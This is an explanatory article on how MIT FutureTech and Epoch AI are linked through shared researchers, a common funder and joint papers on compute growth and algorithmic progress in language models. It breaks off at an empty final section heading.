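# MIT FutureTech's relationship with Epoch AI

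## The two groups and the people and funding they share

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed by Neil Thompson, that studies progress in computing and AI and its effects on the economy. Epoch AI is an independent non-profit institute that collects data on AI systems, tests them, and forecasts how the technology will develop. Researchers from the two groups have written papers together since 2022, mostly about how fast the computation used for AI grows and how fast AI algorithms improve. The groups have never declared a partnership, but a few researchers link them, above all Tamay Besiroglu, who worked in both. One philanthropic funder has also paid for a large part of each group's work.

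### How they began

MIT has published two starting dates for FutureTech. *Neil Thompson*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's profile of the director, gives the founding year as 2019. But the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where Thompson also holds a post, tied the launch to a $13 million grant he won in 2022. Its article, *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, describes a workshop on 30 September and 1 October, after the grant was awarded, as the official opening.

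The two dates are probably compatible. Thompson already had a smaller grant for the same line of research in 2020, and he was to use the 2022 money to hire staff and expand the work of an existing lab. So 2019 looks like the year he started the group, and 2022 the year it launched publicly and got the money to grow.

The idea behind it came from Thompson's work on Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. Chipmakers are now reaching physical limits on how small transistors can get and economic limits on how cheaply they can shrink them. Thompson had traced improvements in weather forecasting, oil exploration, protein folding and machine learning to decades of better chips. The worry was what would happen to these fields, and to economic growth, once chips stopped improving at the old rate.

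According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled information on hundreds of machine-learning models because they thought the field relied too much on hype. Their 2022 paper on trends in the computation used for training did well, and they founded an organisation to continue the work. It had seven founders, with Jaime Sevilla as director and Besiroglu as associate director. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as fiscal sponsor, providing the organisation's legal and financial structure.

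In its launch post, Epoch said it aimed to work out when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its current mission is broader and more measured in tone. It now aims to help people understand what is happening in AI, from a neutral position and using the best available evidence.

### What they study

FutureTech had about 110 researchers in June 2026, half economists and half computer scientists and engineers, Thompson said at the Brookings Institution's *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). He explained the mix by saying that an economist who describes AI as it is today can't say much about where it will go, because that depends on technical details. Someone who starts from how impressive the systems are, he said, tends to assume they will soon be everywhere and ignores what economists know about how technologies spread.

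In the same talk, Thompson made an argument that draws on both the technical and the economic halves of the group. His technical estimate was that extra computing power accounts for about 80% of the improvement in larger models. For the economic part, he compared this to a car industry that goes from the Model T to a Ferrari in a few years. The cars get better, but each one costs far more than the last, and nobody can keep raising the price forever.

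MIT FutureTech's papers from the first half of 2026 cover technical progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips, the pace at which AI will displace workers, and how accurate a firm should make an AI system before it automates a task. Another reports a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Older work on the group's news list includes a study of judges who rely on Wikipedia for legal guidance. The list also includes a survey of 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers on the history of computer algorithms in general, which bears directly on the group's later work with Epoch. That survey found that between 30% and 45% of algorithm families had improved at rates comparable to Moore's law, at least for problems of moderate size.

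Epoch puts more of its effort into things other people can use directly. It maintains public databases of AI models, chips, computing clusters and data centres. The model database contained more than 800 systems by the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* (2023). Epoch also builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems developed with OpenAI. Epoch runs its own evaluations of new models and publishes forecasts. It also sells consulting and commissioned research to AI companies, governments and investment firms. It does not lobby or recommend policies.

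The two groups' work overlaps. Epoch has modelled the effect of AI on economic growth, which is FutureTech's specialty, and FutureTech maintains a public database of its own, which lists more than 700 risks from AI. Both groups also study how much of AI's progress comes from bigger computers and how much from better methods. Most of their joint papers address this question.

### The units of measurement

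A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and its amount of training data.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some authors call it software progress, because better data also contributes. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference year.

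As an invented example, suppose that training a model to a certain test score takes 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and that by 2024 better methods reach the same score with a quarter of that. Algorithmic progress over the two years is then a factor of four, which is equivalent to halving the required compute each year. If a company now trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using the 2024 methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 terms. This is 40 times the compute of the original run, with a factor of ten from hardware and a factor of four from better methods.

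The measure matters because forecasters often use it to state their thresholds. In 2023 Epoch estimated that training an AI able to do most economically useful tasks would take between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ effective FLOP, counting algorithmic progress from 2024. That range spans fourteen orders of magnitude, and Epoch called the method speculative. The date when AI reaches any threshold of this kind depends on how fast algorithms improve as well as on how fast companies buy chips.

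### Besiroglu and Thompson

Besiroglu is the main personal link between the two groups, and his posts at them overlapped. The March 2024 paper behind the joint estimate of algorithmic progress in language models lists him under both Epoch and FutureTech. His biography in Epoch AI's 2022 launch announcement describes him as its associate director and "previously" a researcher at the Future Tech Lab at MIT, which could suggest that he had left MIT by the time Epoch began. But Epoch has clearly revised the announcement since 2022, because it now uses the name "Epoch AI" where the original has "Epoch", so the word "previously" may date from much later. 2024 is not a firm end date for his MIT post either, because authors often list the place where they did the work, even if they have since left.

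MIT treated Besiroglu as one of its own in late 2023. That October, FutureTech held an invitation-only workshop on AI scaling at the MIT Museum, with 15 talks and more than 70 computer scientists, engineers and economists. Afterwards the university interviewed Thompson, Besiroglu and a third researcher, Peter Slattery, about what had come out of it. *What's Next?* (2023), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes Besiroglu only as a researcher, with no mention of Epoch. Epoch listed both the workshop and the FutureTech lab among the places where it had presented its work that year.

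The interview also shows roughly what the two groups had in common at the time. Thompson argued that demand for computation was outgrowing supply, which would make larger models prohibitively expensive and slow the field down. Slattery discussed better chips, better algorithms, combinations of smaller specialised models, and AI-generated training data as possible solutions. Besiroglu was more cautious, saying that the speed of scaling was uncertain and depended on hardware, algorithms and data, all of which needed more research.

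Thompson was one of two advisers Epoch named at its founding. The other was Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded both groups.

Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025. On 17 April, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a start-up that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do people's jobs, with the goal of automating all labour. All three founders came from Epoch. Dyos (2025), in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil would stay at Epoch for "another month or so" and that Matthew Barnett had already left. Besiroglu may have kept an advisory role after that, though Dyos mentions none. Some critics took the move as proof that Epoch's research had been helping AI companies build stronger systems all along. Their complaint is about Epoch's purpose and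 has no direct bearing on whether its earlier measurements are right. For FutureTech, the move meant that the person who had worked for both groups no longer had a full-time post at Epoch.

FutureTech's conferences suggest that the two groups now have less to do with each other. No one from Epoch was among the 16 speakers in *How Fast will AI Automation Happen?* (2025), the programme for October 2025, or the 14 in *Predicting AI's Future* (2026), the programme for the following October. Speaker lists are weak evidence, since Epoch's staff may have attended and organisers have many reasons to invite one person over another. Still, the 2026 theme was Epoch's own subject. Basil Halperin, an economist from the University of Virginia, spoke on forecasting transformative AI, and Thompson then presented a forecast by FutureTech.

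### The use of MIT's name

Epoch at first described the relationship in stronger terms than MIT would accept. In the original launch post, still on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Epoch wrote that it collaborated closely with other organisations, listing MIT CSAIL first, before Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities. The later version on the Effective Altruism Forum leaves MIT out of that sentence. Epoch explained in a footnote that it collaborates with individual researchers from MIT but is "not permitted to use the name of MIT" to imply a close collaboration or partnership with the institution.

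The correction concerns only what an outside organisation may claim about a university, and the same footnote confirms that the people did collaborate. Epoch still describes Thompson as "from MIT CSAIL" in the corrected forum post, but gives only his name in the copy on its own website.

People from the two groups wrote papers together, but there is no later evidence of a formal agreement. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists collaborations and consultations with more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office and the UK government's science department, but not MIT. Epoch may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so an unpaid or low-paid arrangement might not appear. On the MIT side, Thompson's profile names Google, IBM, Amazon, Accenture, Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory as research partners "and others", but does not name Epoch.

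### The common funder

The two groups share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Much of the money for the grants it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Open Philanthropy grants list shows four awards to MIT for Thompson's research on trends in AI and computing. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* (2022) gives the months of the first two, and its 2023 counterpart gives the month of the third. Epoch publishes its own list, which uses the funder's new name even for the older grants.

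| Date | To MIT, for Thompson's research | To Epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2020 | $550,688 | |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | |
| June 2022 | | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | | $188,558 |
| April 2023 | | $6,922,565 |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | |
| April 2024 | | $4,132,488 |
| March 2025 | | $70,000 (FrontierMath) |
| April 2025 | | $8,500,000 |
| 2025, month not given | $3,600,000 | |
| March 2026 | | $2,740,000 (data-centre tracker) |
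| July 2026 | | $600,000 (computing budget) |
| October 2026 | | $22,732,096 |
| Total | $20,339,360 | $47,845,707 |

Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates it to February 2025. Epoch's total has been the larger of the two only since the October 2026 grant. Before that, MIT FutureTech's total was about $25 million and Epoch's was about $20 million.

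Both groups depend heavily on Open Philanthropy. MIT FutureTech has raised "over $25M" since 2019, so Open Philanthropy's share could be as high as four-fifths. MIT FutureTech's other backers include the National Science Foundation, IBM, Accenture and a joint programme of MIT and the US Air Force. Open Philanthropy accounts for about 96% of the donations that Epoch lists with an amount. Its share of Epoch's total income must be lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts, whose value it doesn't publish. Epoch said in 2023 that it wanted to diversify its funding, but it has made little progress among donors.

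The grants help explain why the two groups ask similar questions. Open Philanthropy made its grants to MIT and its first grant to Epoch under the same heading, potential risks from advanced AI. It described three projects funded by the 2020 grant to MIT: how better algorithms affect economic growth, what deep-learning projects cost, and how much computation machine-learning methods use to reach their level of performance. The last is close to the work Epoch's volunteers began a year later, so Open Philanthropy, which wanted those numbers, ended up paying two groups to produce them.

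Nothing in the grant descriptions suggests that Open Philanthropy had a say in what either group found. Most of Epoch's money is general support, which lets Epoch choose its own projects, and Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence. That policy is only modest reassurance, because one donor provides nearly all the donations and an employee of that donor was also an adviser at the start. But the funder wanted forecasts it could rely on, and it's hard to see what it would gain from a particular estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

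Shared authors are a bigger problem for anyone who wants two independent opinions. When Epoch and FutureTech both cite the finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, they are citing one paper with authors from both groups, so a forecaster should count it once.

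## Joint work on computing power and its economic effects

Five papers about computing power connect the two groups, but only one, a 2024 study of the gap between industry and university labs, lists authors from both. The oldest has one author from MIT and came out before Epoch existed. A late-2022 paper on AI and research productivity is FutureTech's alone, though Besiroglu is one of its lead authors. The two most recent are also FutureTech's and have no Epoch author, but they rely heavily on Epoch's data and estimates.

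### How fast training compute grows

The success of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), led Epoch's volunteers to found an organisation. The future Epoch team wrote the paper, and one member, Besiroglu, listed his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without naming a group there. The other authors listed four European universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. None listed Epoch, and Thompson was not an author.

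Developers often don't publish enough information to determine a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain-language summary, describes the two ways the team estimated it. If the model's design was public, they counted the additions and multiplications that training required. Otherwise they worked from the hardware and the training time, which meant guessing what fraction of a chip's top speed the developers achieved. They often assumed 10%, and sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of the paper. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Errors of that size matter little for a trend in which compute grew about ten-billion-fold in twelve years, unless they drift in one direction over time.

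The dataset had 123 "milestone" systems, chosen because they had over 1,000 citations, major historical influence or a clear improvement on earlier results. It counted only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Sevilla and colleagues split the history into three eras, the second beginning with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time of training compute | Range |
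| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

The first rate roughly matches Moore's law. The second, a doubling every six months or fourfold growth a year, was the main result. It corrected a 2018 finding by two OpenAI researchers, who had used 15 systems to calculate a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year.

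The third era was less certain, because the team picked the large-scale models by intuition and afterwards found a statistical threshold that fitted the choice. They said they weren't confident in the distinction, and Epoch later dropped it. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked among the ten largest when it came out. By that definition, frontier compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, whereas the 2022 paper's large-scale trend implies about 2.3×. Epoch still found a slowdown, to about 4.2× a year after 2018, but the estimate depends on choices such as whether to include DeepMind's Go-playing systems.

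The main trend held up much better. The update put growth in training compute across all notable models at 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch also checked whether extrapolating at about that rate could have predicted later models. If compute had grown 4× a year from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5× a year it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵.

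Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4× a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. The database has grown from the original 123 systems to over 3,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. According to the same page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, if training runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

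### Computing power as research capital

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked what would happen to economic growth if scientists in every field came to depend on computers as much as deep-learning researchers do. All three listed MIT FutureTech as their affiliation, and Emery-Xu also listed UCLA's economics department. Besiroglu was also at Epoch by then but didn't list it. The three estimated training compute with a procedure that Sevilla and others had published, which shows Epoch's influence on the method. Open Philanthropy supported the work.

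The argument is that the number of scientists grows roughly with the population, whatever the economy does, while a richer economy can buy more research equipment. If research depends heavily on equipment, new ideas make the economy richer, which pays for more equipment, which produces more ideas. Most research doesn't work like this at present. American universities spend about 4% of their direct research budgets on equipment and software, and even in science and engineering the share usually stays below 20%.

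To measure how deep learning differs, the authors used a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs:

new ideas per year = B × A^θ × S^γ × C^β

A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the skill and number of the scientists, C is computing power, and B is a constant. If β, the exponent on C, is 0.15, then 1% more computing power yields 0.15% more new ideas. In a competitive market, a research organisation would spend a share β/(β+γ) of its budget on computing.

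They estimated the exponents from papers on two standard computer vision tests, one for classifying images and one for finding objects in them. They measured output as each model's improvement in accuracy over the baselines its field used at the time. Author skill was harder to measure, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. The network had to condense its information about each team into a single number, which they used as the measure of skill. This number predicted a paper's later success four to five times as well as the usual measures, such as earlier citations.

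Pooling the two tests gave 136 models, with β estimated at 0.15 to 0.18 and γ at 0.28 to 0.30. Across all versions of the analysis, the estimates implied that labs ought to devote between 29% and 44% of their spending to computing. The analysis included no data on labs' actual budgets.

The growth projection comes from a standard model in which long-run productivity growth equals n(β + γ)/(1 − β − θ), where n is population growth. The authors took θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 from earlier economic studies and set β to match the computing share they had found. They projected productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an American average of 1.2% since 1948 and 0.8% since 2000.

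The percentages are sensitive to θ because the denominator is small. With the same computing shares, a θ of 0.4 gives about 1.6% to 1.7%, and a θ of 0.6 gives 3.2% to 3.9%. The claim that growth would roughly double is less sensitive, because changing θ also changes the model's growth rate for today's economy. The model also describes a steady state, so it can't be used to estimate how long the transition would take.

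A bigger problem is that the study uses two computer vision benchmarks to represent all of science. Besiroglu and colleagues defended this by pointing out that the same kinds of neural network work in many fields. They also found that, in their data, computing power can replace scientists as easily as the formula assumes. But computer vision had cheap labelled images and an agreed way to score results. Developing a drug or a new material requires physical experiments, which more computing power may not speed up much. Besiroglu and colleagues expected people to create the missing data wherever it was valuable enough. That may well happen, but the paper gives no evidence for it. *Research Policy* published the study in 2024, and *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) cites that version.

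### The gap between industry and universities

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) set out to measure who has computing power for research in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, the only one of the five papers that both groups can claim. Besiroglu is listed under both FutureTech and Epoch, Thompson under FutureTech and Lennart Heim under Epoch. The other three authors were at New York University, Brown and Cornell, and two of them also had a FutureTech affiliation. The authors discussed the subject at a workshop FutureTech hosted in July 2022. The core data came from the compute-trends paper's database, which by then covered about 650 models.

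Large models here are those that ranked in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. University labs produced about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, industry labs built 16 alone and universities built one.

The database could exaggerate the shift, because a model could count as notable for being widely used, and companies have more users. The authors therefore excluded models that qualified only through wide use. Other evidence supported the same conclusion. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Across 25 subfields, purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers where abstracts used words like "GPU" and "large-scale"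 more often. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect what academics prefer to study.

University researchers adapted by studying models that companies had released. NeurIPS papers on Google's language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. The authors' main worry was that this gives companies some influence over what outsiders can examine. Academics can criticise a technology without having a stake in it, and they are more likely than companies to publish what they find. Companies have reasons to test their own products, and they see how those products behave with real users. But customers and regulators can't easily judge the risks of AI, so the market may not reward careful testing.

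The paper has no direct measure of scrutiny. Its closest substitute is how often teams released their code, based on 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of purely academic teams did so, and the fitted rate for purely industrial teams was some 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from almost zero to very large. The paper is therefore convincing about who trains large models, but much less convincing about whether anyone checks them.

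Besiroglu and colleagues proposed four remedies:

- Governments should give academics computing power, mainly for work that companies neglect, such as safety, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tropical diseases.
- Funders should support the open sharing of trained models, especially for public benefit.
- Companies should offer outside researchers "structured access", which lets them study a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy.
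- A task force should work out how independent auditors could check developers' claims, and who would pay.

The paper's proposals mostly aim to get more checking out of limited computing power, not to have universities match industry's spending. The paper does not settle the hard part of structured access, which is how much a company must reveal for the research to be useful.

### FutureTech's use of Epoch's data

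A year later, FutureTech researchers argued that the gap might close by itself. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compared a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that always has $1,000 to train a model. All three gave MIT's computer science laboratory as their affiliation, but many of their numbers came from Epoch. They used the 2022 paper for the growth of training compute, which they put at 5× a year, slightly above the 4× its headline figure implies. For algorithms they used the 2024 joint estimate, which works out at 2.8× a year. Hardware improves by 1.4× a year in their model.

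Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the meek one's effective compute grows about 3.9× a year without any extra spending. The leader's grows about 14×. What closes the gap is the scaling law, in which error falls towards a floor and each further multiplication of compute removes less of what remains:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

With these figures, the gap in error peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much.

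To gauge whether a gap of 0.09 is small, the paper uses a test from Epoch's Barnett and Besiroglu, which estimates how many tokens (words or parts of words) an ideal judge would have to read to tell which of two models predicts text better. The judge would need about 13 tokens at the gap's peak and about 30 after ten years. A human reader would need many more, but the convergence is still modest.

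The argument is stronger for people who only want to use a model. Drawing on Epoch's work on prices, the authors assumed that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls 9× a year, so someone with a fixed budget soon catches up with the best. Commercial data were consistent with this, as models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the leaders on a broad test of knowledge. The evidence on training was inconclusive. Using parameter counts as a rough proxy for compute, the authors found a gap that was constant or growing, and it was largest at a time their model did not predict.

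The main weakness is the assumption that AI models only learn to predict a fixed body of human text. There is a limit to how well anyone can do that, so under this assumption the followers must eventually catch up. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that developers now also train models by trial and error and on AI-generated data, where there may be no such limit. A tiny difference in skill can also decide a contest between two systems. Finally, the researchers' model assumes that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms, but FutureTech itself later found that large developers gain most.

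If the argument is right, rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute will stop working, because models below the threshold will also have dangerous abilities. The paper suggested that governments use the years when a few companies are ahead to learn how to handle powerful systems, and that they consider also regulating data and algorithms.

FutureTech then measured the fall in prices itself. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of a study first circulated in 2025, and all four authors were at FutureTech. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark from Epoch's records and multiplied it by the lowest price available at the time, which they found in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. This method accounts for the much longer chains of reasoning that newer models often write before they answer,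 which comparisons of price per token leave out.

The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7× a year, but it was based on so few models that its uncertainty interval includes no decline. Epoch had earlier reported declines of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the task.

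Prices can fall because of competition, better chips or better algorithms. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the authors looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, leaving sellers little room for a markup. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both the science and the mathematics test. After adjusting for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, the authors attributed the remaining factor of about 3.2 to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

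The 3× estimate depends on which models are included. The sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. This is reasonable for estimating what a careful buyer can get, but it also produces some of the measured price decline, since a later model with the same score is included only if it is cheaper. With all open-weight models included, the yearly gain from algorithms drops to 1.9× on mathematics and disappears on the science questions. Even the preferred estimates use only 35 and 30 data points, with 90% intervals running from about 1.5× to 7× or 8×. The 3× estimate is also for the cost of running models, so its closeness to the joint estimate for training doesn't confirm either of them.

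The same study complicates the case for meek models. The cost of running the best model at the time rose between 3× and 18× a year. On the science questions, the scores of models below a fixed price levelled off while the top score kept rising, and roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. On mathematics and software, cheap models improved about as fast as expensive ones. The compute divide also affects the testing of models. Gundlach and colleagues noted that a single benchmark run can now cost thousands of dollars, which academic groups struggle to pay.

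Forecasters have started to use the 3× figure. In the GovAI paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed stock of chips. The computing power needed to run a model determines how many of these AI researchers the chips can support. Tadepalli treated FutureTech's figure as the best available measure, but it came from few open models over a short period, so he averaged it with three estimates based on training to get a rate of about 2.5× a year. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, a share that Tadepalli warned against reading as a probability. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

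## The joint estimate of algorithmic progress in language models

The two groups' best-known joint result is the eight-month halving time for language models. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who posted the paper in March 2024 and revised it for that year's NeurIPS conference.

Seven of the nine authors listed Epoch as an affiliation: Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, David Owen, Robi Rahman, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla. Besiroglu also listed FutureTech, as did the other two authors, Thompson and Zifan Carl Guo, an MIT undergraduate. Ho and Besiroglu were joint first authors. According to Epoch AI's page on the paper, Besiroglu still advises Epoch on research.

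MIT CSAIL publicised the paper too, as the work of researchers from Epoch, FutureTech and Northeastern University, where Atkinson had a second affiliation.

### How the method works

The method came from a study of image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier measured how much compute later models needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model, and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that this kind of estimate could change about tenfold depending on whether the chosen level of performance was easy or hard to reach. They instead fitted one formula to the published results of many models, using an extended version of a dataset from an earlier paper by Thompson and others. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

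The team collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the test score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the method needs. The main fit used at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with many models wouldn't dominate.

The scores came from WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Researchers had used both for years, so old and new models could be roughly compared on them. The score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, L.

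The starting point was a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants. The law describes models that all use the same methods. To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

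N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A billion parameters in 2023 then count for more than a billion did in 2013, and the same goes for data. For each term, the fit gives the exponent (α or β) and the yearly rate at which the term shrinks when N and D stay the same. Dividing the rate by the exponent gives a or b. Effective parameters double in T_N = ln 2 / a years, and effective data in T_D = ln 2 / b years.

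Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. A doubling time is inversely proportional to a growth rate, which gives:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the time better methods alone take to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed to reach a fixed score.

The preprint's fitted values can serve as an example. For parameters, the exponent is 0.068 and the yearly rate is 0.004, so a is about 0.059 and effective parameters take 11.8 years to double. For data, the exponent is 0.040 and the yearly rate is 0.036, so b is 0.9 and effective data double in 0.77 years, or a little over nine months. Then:

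1/T_C = 1/11.8 + 1/0.77 ≈ 1.38

T_C is therefore about 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. If a model took 10²² FLOP to train, one with the same score would take about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP a year later. The published figure of 8.4 months differs because it is the median of 100 refits to random resamples of the data.

Almost all the progress in this example comes from better use of data, but the split between parameters and data isn't reliable. Neither rate was statistically significant by itself, and in the refits a higher rate for parameters tended to go with a lower rate for data, so the total is estimated much more precisely than either part.

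The authors compared about 90 versions of the formula. They fitted each version to all the models but one, predicted the one they left out, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose has separate constants A and B for each benchmark but a single rate of progress, and it leaves out E, which the data were too noisy to estimate. One other version predicted very slightly better, but it needed two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each benchmark.

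### What they found

The preferred estimate was a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, much faster than Moore's law. The authors also tested whether the rate of progress changed at some point between 2016 and 2020. It was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other cut-off years showed little difference. The authors didn't think this was strong evidence of a change.

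Even so, scale contributed more than algorithms. The team divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. Suppose you turn a 2012 model into GPT-3 by changing, one at a time, its size, its training data, and how efficiently it uses each. The improvement you attribute to each change depends on the order, so the technique averages over all possible orders. For this pair of models, about 81% of the improvement came from more parameters and data, and 19% from better algorithms.

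The published ranges for shares of the credit for progress are 60–95% for compute and data and 5–40% for algorithms. These ranges match the spread between different pairs of models and are not a margin of error. Algorithms get about 41% of the credit for progress from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to an improved recurrent network of 2016, but only 5% for progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 a year later. The rate of algorithmic progress showed no sign of slowing, so the authors' preferred explanation for the falling share was that companies started to spend much more on compute around 2018.

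The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies most of today's language models, was the largest single innovation measured in "Algorithmic progress in language models". The paper's formula includes a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, estimated at 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with scale that an older design would need about 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. The central figure equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. It could be too low, because transformers make better use of long passages of text and the paper didn't control for passage length.

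"Algorithmic progress in language models" also estimates the gain from the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed developers how to divide compute better between parameters and data. The preprint put the gain at between 1.75× and 4×, depending on the size of the model, but the NeurIPS version lowered it to between 1.25× and 1.6×. Epoch AI's summary still gives the gain as 8 to 16 months of progress. If compute requirements halve every eight months, the later figures correspond to only about three to five months.

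### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

Ho and colleagues then extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and wrote that better algorithms had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute had grown roughly a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold.

The 22,000 figure doesn't follow from the headline rate. Doubling every eight months for nine years gives about an 11,600-fold gain (2^13.5), and the preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold gain.

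According to a figure caption, the extrapolation uses an aggregate estimate, which pools the results of several versions of the formula. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, the aggregate halving time is 7.5 months, which gives about 21,600 over nine years. This doesn't fully explain the 22,000 figure, because the preprint already had it when the aggregate was 7.8 months. That rate gives about 14,700 over nine years and would need about five more months to reach 22,000, so Ho and colleagues may have counted from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2023.

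Small differences in the halving time greatly affect the estimated gain over nine years. The NeurIPS version's preferred estimate of 6.1 months would give a gain of over 200,000-fold.

The authors called the extrapolation naive. They didn't see a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data, so no direct observation supports the number. They wouldn't have expected to see one, since nobody in 2014 was training language models with huge amounts of compute. They also warned that some innovations help large models much more than small ones, a claim FutureTech later tested. For that reason, they saw no compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

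### The statistical weaknesses

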